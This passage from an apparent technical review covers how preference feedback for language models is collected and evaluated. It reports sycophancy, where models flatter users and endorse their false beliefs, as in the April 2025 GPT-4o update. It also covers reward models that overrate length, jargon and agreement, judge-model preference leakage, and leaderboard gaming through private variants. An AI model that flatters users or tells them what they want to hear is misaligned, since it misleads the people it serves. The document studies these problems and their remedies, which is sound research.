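A high score means the model represents the two answers similarly, even if their wording differs. The score was better than other similarity measures at identifying the pairs that contributed most to displacement. Removing high-scoring pairs prevented the fall in refusals, and worked better than the common remedy of adding a loss term that rewards imitating the chosen answer.

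Similarity and margin filters remove different pairs. Two solutions to a sum that differ only in the last digit have a wide margin, because one is right and the other wrong, but the model may represent them almost identically. Deng and colleagues' margin filter would tend to keep such a pair, while a CHES similarity filter would tend to remove it. The pair is still useful for training a reward model, which must learn this kind of distinction and doesn't assign probabilities to answers that training could displace.

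## How do annotators' biases become habits of the model?

Suppose two answers are equally good but one is longer, and annotators choose the longer one 60% of the time. A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on many such pairs scores the longer answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Best-of-2 sampling then returns the longer answer every time, even though 40% of the labels favoured the shorter one. It also returns the longer answer when the shorter one is slightly better, as long as the better quality adds less than 0.41 to the shorter answer's score.

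Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty amplifies the length bias less, but only if the penalty is strong. The ideal policy multiplies the odds of the longer answer by exp(0.41/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If the policy wrote long and short answers equally often before training, it writes the long one 60% of the time when β is 1 and 98% of the time when β is 0.1 (own calculation).

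With a systematic bias, more labels only make the team more confident in the wrong gap. The 95% range for the gap narrows from 0.02–0.83 after 100 labels to 0.37–0.45 after 10,000 (own calculation). If the labels had been flipped at random instead, each answer would have been preferred 50% of the time, and more labels would have brought the learned gap closer to zero.

### When optimisation amplifies a bias

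Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens for sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a user's false belief. Let p be the share of the starting policy's answers that agree with the false belief. The ideal policy under a KL penalty changes this share by

$$\Delta p = \frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing answers, m₀ is the same average over the correcting answers, and Z is the average over all answers. Agreement becomes more common if m₁ is larger than m₀. A policy that almost always corrects the user usually changes little, because p(1−p) is then close to zero.

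With a strong penalty, agreement increases if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones, but with a weak penalty, a few very high scores can decide the result. Suppose all correcting answers score 1, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 1% score 2. If the policy starts with half of each, agreement falls to 28% with β at 1 but rises to over 99% with β at 0.1 (own calculation). Increasing n in best-of-n has a similar effect to weakening the penalty.

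The reward gap between agreeing with the user and correcting them comes from pairs with one answer of each kind. If the Bradley–Terry model fits, the gap is the average log-odds of annotators choosing the agreeing answer in those pairs, so it depends on the strength of each preference as well as its direction. Suppose annotators choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time on nine pairs and 1% of the time on a tenth. The average log-odds is then about −0.1, so the reward model slightly favours correction even though most annotators prefer agreement on nine of the ten pairs (own calculation).

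Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions to which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on 30–40% of the questions. Best-of-n sampling made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others. The score gaps predicted this change even though they came from a different model's answers, so the result does not depend on measuring the same samples twice.

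### Length, lists and confident tone

Longer answers often contain more information, so a preference for them may be partly justified. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) isolates five features using pairs of answers that differ mainly in one of them: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or sycophancy. To make each pair, a language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites, rather than a rewrite and the original, keeps the effects of rewriting itself out of the result. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

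In tests, four reward models and three judge models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs and the version with a list in 89.5%. The preference for lists is stronger but mostly harmless, because people liked the lists too. The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on only about 15% of the list pairs, compared with more than half of the pairs for vagueness and for jargon.

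All four reward models had been trained on an older Skywork data set, so Bharadwaj and colleagues checked 2,500 of its pairs. Annotators had chosen the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had jargon. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models exaggerate small imbalances in their training data. This is plausible, but they did not train a comparison model on data without the imbalances, so some of the reward models' preference for these features may come from the base models.

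Human labels do not always favour longer responses, as Bansal and colleagues' 2023 data showed. Models can also become wordier before preference tuning begins, as in the Amazon recipe described earlier.

The clearest result on formatting in a tuned policy comes from an experiment by Geng and colleagues, in which DPO turned a small preference for more headings into answers full of headings.

The evidence on confident tone is more indirect. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) included assertiveness among 23 features of answers in human preference data, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap, in log-odds, between a model's most probable and second most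 probable answers to multiple-choice questions. Training after the base model multiplied this gap by between 2 and 20, while accuracy on three of the four data sets moved by only a few points. This result cannot show that annotators reward a confident tone, because the gap grew during supervised fine-tuning as well as DPO, and a high internal probability is different from confident wording.

### Agreement with the user

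Sharma and colleagues provided the first detailed evidence that human annotators reward sycophancy in preference data. They had GPT-4 label 23 features in 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and fitted a logistic regression to predict the annotators' choices. The regression was right on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive. Annotators also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal.

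On a test of 266 common misconceptions, the reward model behind Claude 2 preferred a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception to a brief correction 95% of the time. When the correction explained the mistake, the model preferred the false answer in 45% of the hardest cases. The 95% figure overstates its preference for agreement, because each false answer was the one that a similar reward model scored highest out of 4,096 samples, while people wrote the brief corrections and gave no details. Human judges usually chose the explained correction, but less often when the misconception was harder.

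The effects on tuned models were mixed. As reinforcement learning of Claude 2 progressed, the model increasingly praised work that users said they liked and repeated their mistakes about who wrote a poem. Best-of-n sampling from an earlier model, using the same reward model, reduced the repetition of users' mistakes and made answers depend less on users' suggestions. Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began.

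In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) revisited the preference data and graded both whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. Earlier work often didn't separate agreeing with a user who is right, which is good behaviour, from agreeing with one who is wrong.

| Data set | Chosen answer agrees more | Equal | Chosen answer agrees less | Margin | Wins for the more agreeable answer, without ties |
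|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference for agreement weak, since the margins are small and often largest where agreement is appropriate. The preference looks stronger in the last column (own calculation). When two answers differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won 59% of the time in two of the sets, close to the 60% in the length example. Not all of this is bias, because the more agreeable answer may have been better in other ways. But optimisation can still turn a small preference in the labels into a strong habit of the model.

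The data sets also differ most when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim: the margin was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of an open website, while Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. The prompts and answers differ as well, so the protocol may not fully explain the gap.

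### How much does the preference stage add?

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue that most sycophancy is in place before preference tuning starts. They ran three sycophancy benchmarks on the released checkpoints of SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. After supervised fine-tuning, every model already had at least 92% of the score it would have after preference tuning. Preference tuning raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. The average change across all nine was +0.3 points (own calculation).

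This is good evidence that preference tuning did not cause most of the sycophancy in these models, but it is much weaker evidence about the influence of human annotators. As earlier sections described, the preference pairs for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 did not rely on human labels. Yang and colleagues also point out that other preference-tuned language models wrote much of the supervised fine-tuning data. Human preferences could therefore have entered through that data.

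Yao and colleagues help explain why studies disagree about where sycophancy begins. They tested 13 checkpoints from five model families and found two behaviours with different origins. Every base model already shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor's suggestion than to an unreliable stranger's. Giving up a correct answer when the user merely objected was rare in most base models and more common in every later checkpoint. The preference stage had mixed effects on this second behaviour, as DPO made Tülu 3 less likely to give up a correct answer but OLMo 2 more likely.

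These results fit Shapira and colleagues' theory that optimisation can increase or decrease sycophancy, depending on the reward gap. If the gap favours agreement on 30–40% of prompts, average sycophancy could easily change only slightly while the model becomes more sycophantic on particular subjects.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

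OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* came out within days and attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its more detailed follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), dated 2 May, explained that the update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of the changes was an extra reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

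Before the release, offline tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It decided to release the model because of the trial results, and later called this the wrong decision.

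The trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of signal that the update had added to training. If users approve of flattery, a model trained on their approval will tend to flatter them and therefore do well in such a trial.

OpenAI's account of the causes is cautious. Its early assessment was that each change looked beneficial alone but may have contributed in combination, and that together they weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. (Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points across 14 models.)

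Adding a reward can reverse a model's behaviour even if the original reward stays the same. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and an approval reward scores the flattering one 2 points higher. The honest answer leads by 0.7 points if approval gets 10% of the total weight, but trails by 0.2 if it gets 40% (own calculation). Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the weights it used or reports training runs with one change removed at a time. OpenAI's view that the thumbs data contributed is an informed judgement, and the common claim that the data alone caused the problem goes beyond what OpenAI published.

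The company promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when trial results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some models early. In its first account, it had promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback.

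### Why approval buttons are a different protocol

A thumbs-up looks like a rating on a two-point scale, but it differs from an annotator's rating in ways that favour agreeable answers.

Users choose whether to rate an answer, so approval among raters can differ from satisfaction among all users. Suppose a flattering answer and a plain one each satisfy 70% of users. If 2% of satisfied users and 2% of dissatisfied users rate each answer, both get 70% approval. If flattery makes satisfied users twice as likely to rate, the flattering answer's approval rises to 82%, although it satisfies no more people (own calculation). A company can see how many people rated an answer, but not what the others thought.

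When an annotator rates a single answer with a tap, their mood and the pleasantness of the topic affect the score directly, whereas in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt, these influences affect both answers. A user who sees only an answer praising a business plan may approve of that answer, even if they would have preferred one that listed the plan's flaws.

Finally, users rate an answer before they know its consequences. Advice to quit a job can feel supportive at the time and turn out badly months later. A paid annotator does not see the consequences either, but has less reason to want a particular answer. User ratings are still useful for finding failures because, as OpenAI notes, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. They are much weaker evidence that an answer was good for the user.

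### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to add training pairs in which the rejected answer has the unwanted feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs where neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and left the preferred answer unchanged. Further training on these pairs, mixed with ordinary ones, reduced the reward models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the RewardBench score barely changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length.

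For lists it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, and for sycophancy from 40.6% to 44.4%. The models had not favoured either feature more than people did, so the new pairs overcorrected. The design carries this risk because the feature appears only in losing answers, so the model may learn that it is always bad. A team first needs human judgements to find out which features its reward model overrates, and then needs a rewritten answer for every new pair. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not tune a policy with the corrected models.

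Rebalancing existing data avoids the rewriting. In HH-RLHF, the more agreeable answer would win as often as it loses if 10.6% of all pairs were dropped, all from those it won (own calculation). But this would also discard many cases in which the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore recommend checking and reweighting the data separately for valid and invalid claims. That requires a validity label for every claim. On about 92% of examples, their automatic grader matched people's final judgement of whether agreement was inappropriate.

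A penalty changes the reward instead of the data. To correct for length, a team can include the difference in length between two answers as a separate term when fitting the Bradley–Terry model, then leave that term out when scoring answers. If longer answers are more complete, this also removes credit for useful detail. Controlling length also did not prevent overoptimisation in the study of DPO-type methods described in the previous section.

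For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs:

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \beta \ln \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

In the earlier example with β at 0.1, subtracting 0.54 from every agreeing answer's score would return agreement from over 99% to its original 50% (own calculation). The penalty cannot improve on the starting policy, which is a serious limit if that policy is already sycophantic, as Yang and colleagues found. It also needs a way to recognise false beliefs and a reliable detector of agreement. The policy may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not test their version, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n.

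An easier option is to add a request for truthful answers before the conversation that the reward model scores. When Sharma and colleagues did this with the Claude 2 reward model, best-of-n sampling consistently chose less sycophantic answers. On the misconceptions, the prompted reward model still did much worse than a perfect one would have.

Replacing people with judge models does not remove the bias either. The judge models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred the sycophantic version in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. A judge's written criteria also affect how sycophantic the trained model becomes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained two versions of a small model, one with judge criteria that stressed values such as empathy and social harmony, and one with matching criteria that played them down. The first version agreed inappropriately 2.95 points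 more often. The team had chosen values likely to cause this, and randomly chosen values moved the result in both directions.

The last remedy is to have one person write the prompt and another judge the answers. Shapira and colleagues suggest that people who judge answers to their own prompts will reward agreement more, because they may share the mistaken belief in the prompt. Nobody has tested this directly. In Sharma and colleagues' experiment, the judges had not written the prompts and still sometimes chose the false answer, so separating the roles would not be enough. Separation also means paying a second person to read the conversation, and that person may not know what an ambiguous question meant. Before using it for all their data, a team could measure the benefit by having the writer and an independent judge label the same few hundred pairs.

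## Why can an evaluation favour a model trained on the same kind of feedback?

An evaluation cannot expose a bias that it shares with the training labels. This weakened the trial of the GPT-4o update, which counted the same button presses that had helped to train the model. Bansal and colleagues found a subtler case in the second half of their 2023 study. GPT-3.5-Turbo supplied the training labels and people judged the final answers, so the two stages shared only the feedback protocol.

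### Two reward models, two ways of judging

The team trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new prompts, each reward model picked the best of 64 answers from Alpaca-7B. Crowdworkers then judged each pick against an answer from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, in two ways. In one, they compared the two answers directly. In the other, they rated each answer from 1 to 7, and the higher rating won. A tie counted as half a win.

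When people compared answers, a randomly chosen Alpaca answer had a win rate of 33.9%, the ratings-trained version 39.2% and the comparison-trained version 45.1%. When people rated answers instead, the ratings-trained version gained 5.0 points over a random answer and the comparison-trained version gained 4.3. Bansal and colleagues conclude that each way of judging favours the model trained on the same kind of feedback.

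For human judges, only part of that claim has much support. With 553 prompts, the 95% margin on a single win rate is about 4 points either way, so the 0.7-point lead under ratings is well within sampling error. A better test adds the comparison-trained version's lead when judged by comparisons to the ratings-trained version's lead when judged by ratings. This sum, called the matching advantage below, should be about zero if the choice of protocol doesn't affect which version looks better. The table gives it in percentage points (own calculations from the published win rates).

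| Experiment | Judge | Comparison-trained lead, judged by comparisons | Ratings-trained lead, judged by ratings | Matching advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64, Alpaca reward models | People | 5.9 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Best-of-64, RoBERTa reward models | GPT-3.5 | 3.4 | 5.7 | 9.1 |
| The same, with ratings converted to pairs | GPT-3.5 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| Fine-tuning on the picked answers | GPT-3.5 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

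The margin of error on the matching advantage is about 8 points if the four win rates vary independently, and about 6 if the two versions tend to win on the same prompts. Neither margin accounts for chance variation in training the reward models. The human result falls between the two, so it is suggestive at best. The result with RoBERTa-Large, a much smaller language model, is clearer. The ratings-trained version had the higher win rate when GPT-3.5 gave ratings (47.7% to 42.0%), and the comparisons-trained version had the higher win rate when GPT-3.5 made comparisons (47.3% to 43.9%).

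The RoBERTa result also shows that the effect doesn't depend on using Alpaca to score its own answers. About two thirds of the advantage remained when the ratings were converted to preference pairs and both reward models were trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, so the earlier use of regression for the ratings model doesn't fully explain the effect. Conversion left the ratings version with fewer usable pairs, because many were ties, but that cannot explain why it still won when judged by ratings.

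In the last experiment, the team fine-tuned Alpaca on the picked answers to see whether the effect depends on best-of-n. Both leads are in the expected direction, but they are too small to rule out that dependence.

### Why a shared criterion helps

A matching advantage requires ratings and comparisons to reward different things. If both were noisy measures of the same quality, the two reward models would learn to score the same answers highly, and the more accurate one would tend to win under either protocol. The GPT-3.5 result is therefore better evidence of a systematic difference than the 60% disagreement rate, much of which could be noise.

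Suppose correctness and polish vary independently and equally among 64 answers, and that ratings reward only correctness while comparisons reward both equally. Picking the best answer by one kind of feedback raises the score on that kind by about 2.3 standard deviations, but raises the score on the other by only 1.7, or 71% as much (own calculation). Each policy therefore looks better when it is evaluated with the kind of feedback used to select its answers.

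If two criteria differ, even if both are bad, an evaluation based on either one would favour the model trained on it. A model's win under the protocol used to train it shows that optimisation worked, but it cannot show which protocol is closer to what users need.

### Comparisons and distracting features

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether an irrelevant feature influences judge models more when they compare answers than when they score them one at a time.

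Their controlled test used 400 prompts, each with three formatting rules that a program could check. Both answers in a pair followed all three rules, but GPT-4 had rewritten one to be more assertive, more long-winded or more flattering. The judges, four open models from the Llama and Qwen families, were told to consider only the formatting rules, so the right verdict was always a tie. They gave both answers the same absolute score in 85–93% of pairs, but declared a tie in only 2–7% of comparisons, even though the prompt offered that option.

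A second test used answers from MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions. The team recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, had another model rewrite the losing answer with one of the three features, and then had the judge evaluate the pair again. The rewrite reversed about 35% of verdicts based on direct comparison, but only 9% of those based on absolute scores. The three features had nearly the same effect.

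Comparing answers side by side probably gives style more influence. If two answers are equally good on the stated criterion, a judge asked to choose between them tends to decide on style, while a judge that sees one answer at a time can give both the same score. This could produce a matching advantage like the one in Bansal and colleagues' study, because a reward model trained on comparisons could learn to favour assertive answers that later comparisons also favour. Neither study tested this link.

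The 35% figure is harder to interpret than the results on formatting. A politer or more confident answer to an open question may really be better, so some reversals may be reasonable. The experiment also has no neutral rewrite as a control, so it doesn't show how often any change of wording reverses a verdict. All four judges are open models from 2024. Tripathi and colleagues left out GPT judges, partly because those judges strongly favoured one answer position.

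Absolute scores are also less affected by distracting features partly because they don't capture many small differences, including real differences in accuracy. In another test, the team made answers from the three lowest-ranked of six models more assertive. Rankings based on comparisons changed sharply, while those based on scores were more stable. But the scores had placed GPT-4 among the bottom three, alongside the much weaker LLaMA-13B, so the more stable ranking was not necessarily more accurate.

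Ratings are therefore the safer choice when the criterion is explicit and many answers will meet it equally well, as with following instructions. In the formatting test, comparisons became much less accurate when an answer that followed every rule was paired with an assertive one that broke one or two, while ratings hardly changed. Comparisons are more useful for choosing between good answers that would all score 6, as long as the judge can call a tie.

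### When one model labels and judges

In three of the four experiments in the table above, GPT-3.5 both supplied the training labels and judged the results. Part of the matching advantage in those three could come from using the same model for both.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured how much a shared model matters. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned a copy of a small "student" model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other. If W_ii is the win rate that judge i gives its own student against judge j's student, and W̄_i is the average of the win rates that both judges give that student, the leakage score is

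$$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-\bar{W}_i}{\bar{W}_i} + \frac{W_{jj}-\bar{W}_j}{\bar{W}_j}\right)$$

If each judge gives its own student 60% and the other judge's student 40%, the score is 20%. The table gives average scores on two benchmarks for students built on Mistral-7B, with GPT-4o and Gemini as the starting pair.

| How the judge is related to the training data | Leakage score |
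|---|---|
| The judge wrote the training answers | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them | 19.3–22.3% |
| A close relative of the judge wrote them | 8.9% |
| A newer model from the judge's family wrote them | 2.8% |
| The judge only labelled preference pairs, for DPO | 5.2% |
| The judge's answers appeared only as examples in the prompt | −2.7% |

The DPO row is closest to preference tuning. Its score of 5.2% would result if a judge gave its own student 52.6% and the other judge gave that student 47.4%. This is much smaller than the effect of writing the answers, perhaps because both answers in each pair came from other models. The result also comes from a single pair of judges and one small student, and the −2.7% in the last row suggests that scores of a few points may not mean much.

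A bias of even a few points would matter when two methods are close. Oh and colleagues, for example, measured win rates with the same judge that labelled their training data. The bias may partly cancel when random and active selection are compared, since they shared that judge, but it could inflate each method's gain over the starting policy.

Judges from different companies may still share a bias, which the leakage score would not detect because it only measures disagreement between two judges. For GPT-4o and Llama, the score was −0.1% with Mistral students and 1.7% with Qwen students, while both pairs involving Gemini scored above 16%. Li and colleagues treat the low scores as an exception to the general pattern, but these scores could also mean that GPT-4o and Llama favour similar answers.

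Much of the effect comes from style. The judges identified their own students' answers at roughly chance level, but a small classifier trained on the answers identified the student 82.4% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits, the leakage score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was also smaller on mathematics than on writing and other subjective tasks.

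The team also tested remedies on pairs of answers that people had judged, where one answer in each pair came from a model trained on GPT-4's output. They measured bias as how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured that answer than wrongly rejected it, which was 17.8 points before any remedy. Asking GPT-4 to be fair (18.3) or paraphrasing the answers (18.7) did not reduce the bias, but adjusting the scores with a separate calibration set reduced it to 7.3. The paraphrasing result conflicts with the style test, so rewriting answers is not yet a reliable fix.

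### Public voting sites

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, compares models in pairs on a large scale. A user enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and reports each model's strength on chess's Elo scale. A model with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64% of the votes that aren't ties, and one with a 10-point lead about 51%.

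The person who wrote the prompt usually casts the vote, which may favour agreeable answers, as the previous section explained. In Arena's video contests, however, LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* says that other people can also vote on the same pair of videos, and that a separate ranking counts only the votes of the prompt's author. Arena can therefore check whether prompt authors vote differently from other people.

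Since 2024, Arena has also used style control, which applies the previous section's correction for length to other features of style as well:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r_A - r_B + \gamma(s_A - s_B)\big)$$

Here s measures features such as length and the number of headings, and γ is their estimated effect on votes. Suppose model A wins 60% of votes against B, a lead of 0.41 on the log-odds scale, and its longer answers account for 0.20 of that lead. The adjusted lead is 0.21, which corresponds to winning 55% of votes (own calculation). The adjustment cannot remove the effect of a confident or flattering tone unless someone measures that tone.

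If a site counts each tie as half a win, the gaps between models also shrink, as they do in a reward model.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) analysed about 2 million Chatbot Arena votes on 243 models. It found that some companies could test many private variants of a model and publish only the best one's score. Meta had 27 such variants on the site in the weeks before it released Llama 4. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the site.

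The gain from private testing has two sources, and the first is luck. Even if all the variants are identical, the highest score will be too high. Singh and colleagues submitted the same Cohere model twice and got scores of 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Arena correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary sampling error, but publishing only the higher score would still be misleading.

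The two sides disagree about the size of this effect. In one passage, Singh and colleagues put the gain in their simulation at about 100 points for 10 variants, and in another at about 50 points for 20. Arena objected that the result depends on an arbitrarily chosen spread in the variants' scores, and estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. A simple estimate for identical variants under the same conditions is 14 points, close to Arena's figure, but it rises to 25 if each variant has only 1,000 votes (own calculation). This part of the gain fades once new votes arrive.

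The other source is real differences between variants. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of 27 is about 40 points above the average, and new votes will not remove that lead (own calculation). Arena regards finding the best variant as a benefit of testing, and it is one if the votes measure what matters. But this is also best-of-27 selection with the site's voters in place of a reward model, and the same kind of voter then determines the chosen model's public score.

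The Llama 4 launch was a more direct example. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena that the site's operators described as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They said that Meta should have made this clearer, and they added the publicly available version to the site.

Companies also receive data from Arena that they can use for training. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on data mixtures of the same size but with different shares of Arena data. Raising that share from 0% to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark of similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a judge model, so the result cannot show how much a model would gain on Arena itself. This objection is fair, but the experiment still shows that training on prompts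 like those in a test can raise a model's score on that test without a similar gain elsewhere.

Companies had uneven access to these data. On their busiest days, models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of contests, compared with 3.3% for Reka, a smaller company. If the Bradley–Terry model fits, uneven sampling does not bias the scores, but it makes some much more precise than others. A model with ten times as many votes has a confidence interval about a third as wide.

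A dispute over the share of open models was largely about which models count as open. Arena criticised a figure of 8.8% and gave 40.9% instead. The paper's current figures are 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models with only their weights available, or 38.6% in total.

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, addresses some of the criticisms. A model tested privately now has a preliminary score until enough votes arrive after its release, and a company that shows its model on Arena before a wider release must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical. Arena lists retired models publicly and reweights votes to correct for uneven sampling. However, companies can still test several private variants and withdraw them, and Arena still sends them the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and limit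 the number of variants.

### Designing the evaluation

A team can check for a matching advantage by judging its policies under two protocols on the same prompts. If one policy is trained on ratings and another on comparisons, this is the four-way test that Bansal and colleagues used. Measuring the matching advantage to within 5 points takes between about 770 and 1,540 prompts, depending on how often the policies win on the same prompts (own calculation). If the protocols favour different policies, averaging the results hides the disagreement. It is more useful to read the answers on which the protocols disagree and decide which verdict reflects the product's purpose.

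The evaluation should also use different annotators from those who labelled the training data. If the judge is a model, this means checking where the training answers, the pair labels and the reward model came from. A team that must use a related judge can add an unrelated one and report both results. It should also have people judge a sample, because two judge models can share a bias, as GPT-4o and Llama may.

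An evaluation needs to report preferences alongside task outcomes, such as whether code runs or a booking goes through. In the experiment where a model learned to return empty answers, its win rate rose while its accuracy on standard tests collapsed. Outcome checks can contain errors too. Arena's agent rankings include a measure of how reliably agents run computer commands. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* notes that simple rules had counted some correct tests and empty searches as failures, so a judge model now decides which failures are real. This makes the measure more accurate but brings back the risk that training and evaluation share a judge.

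Finally, a win rate should be reported with the share of ties and a confidence interval. On 553 prompts, a win rate of 52% could come from 52% wins and 48% losses, with a margin of error of about 4.2 points. If ties count as half a win, it could also come from 12% wins, 80% ties and 8% losses, with a margin of about 1.9 points (own calculation). The first result is compatible with no difference between the models, while the second is evidence of a real difference that affects few prompts.

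## How should a team with a fixed budget collect and curate feedback?

A team has to make most of its decisions before it pays for the first label, because cleaning can remove bad labels but can't supply answers the team never sampled or votes it never stored. A workable order is to decide what the data are for, choose the feedback protocol, write the instructions, run a pilot, collect in batches, audit, filter, train a small test model, and revise.

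### Purpose and protocol

The same response pairs rarely suit every use. In the ActiveUltraFeedback experiments, pairs with one response from a large model and one from a small model were the best data for DPO and the worst for a reward model. An evaluation set needs several labels on each pair, from people who did not label the training data. Before buying labels, the team should agree on which measurement they are meant to improve and write it down.

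Some preference labels cost almost nothing because a program can check them instead of a person. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes building such pairs from a constraint. For example, a model writes a short poem about a goldfish twice, once with an instruction to start each sentence with "g" and once without. The team stores both poems under the prompt that includes the instruction, and labels the poem that was written with the instruction as chosen.

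For matters of taste, a reasonable default is a comparison that also records the strength of the preference and allows both a tie and "neither answer is valid". Ratings are better when the criteria are explicit or the product needs a fixed cutoff. Annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference gave both, rating each answer from 1 to 5 on five scales before stating a preference. Adding the preference takes little extra effort because the annotator has already read the answers, although people will tend to keep it consistent with their ratings. A protocol is probably failing if most labels fall on one or two options, as when GPT-3.5-Turbo gave mostly 5s and 6s.

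### What the format costs

For k answers to one prompt, a team can buy k ratings or k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, so five answers need 5 ratings or 10 comparisons. Bansal and colleagues paid $150 for 24,600 ratings from GPT-3.5-Turbo and $600 for 46,500 comparisons, each asked in both orders. That is 0.61 cents per rating and 1.29 cents per comparison. A single request to the model therefore cost about the same under either protocol, and the difference comes from the number of requests (own calculations):

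| Labels on five answers to one prompt | Requests | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Five ratings | 5 | 3.0 cents |
| Four comparisons in a chain, both orders | 8 | 5.2 cents |
| All ten comparisons, one order | 10 | 6.5 cents |
| All ten comparisons, both orders | 20 | 12.9 cents |

A chain compares the first answer with the second, the second with the third, and so on. Five scores have only four independent gaps between them, so the chain's four comparisons are enough to place all five answers on one scale. The other six comparisons make the estimates more precise.

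With two answers per prompt, ratings and comparisons cost about the same, at 1.2 cents for two ratings and 1.3 cents for one comparison in both orders. With five answers, ratings appear to cost about a quarter as much, but much of that saving may not be real. GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings produced a winner in 42.6% of pairs, and that winner was confirmed by direct comparison in only 14.3% of all pairs. If the team's standard is direct comparison, each confirmed winner cost 2.1 cents through ratings and 2.4 cents through comparisons (own calculation). A team that bought only ratings would also not know which winners direct comparison would confirm.

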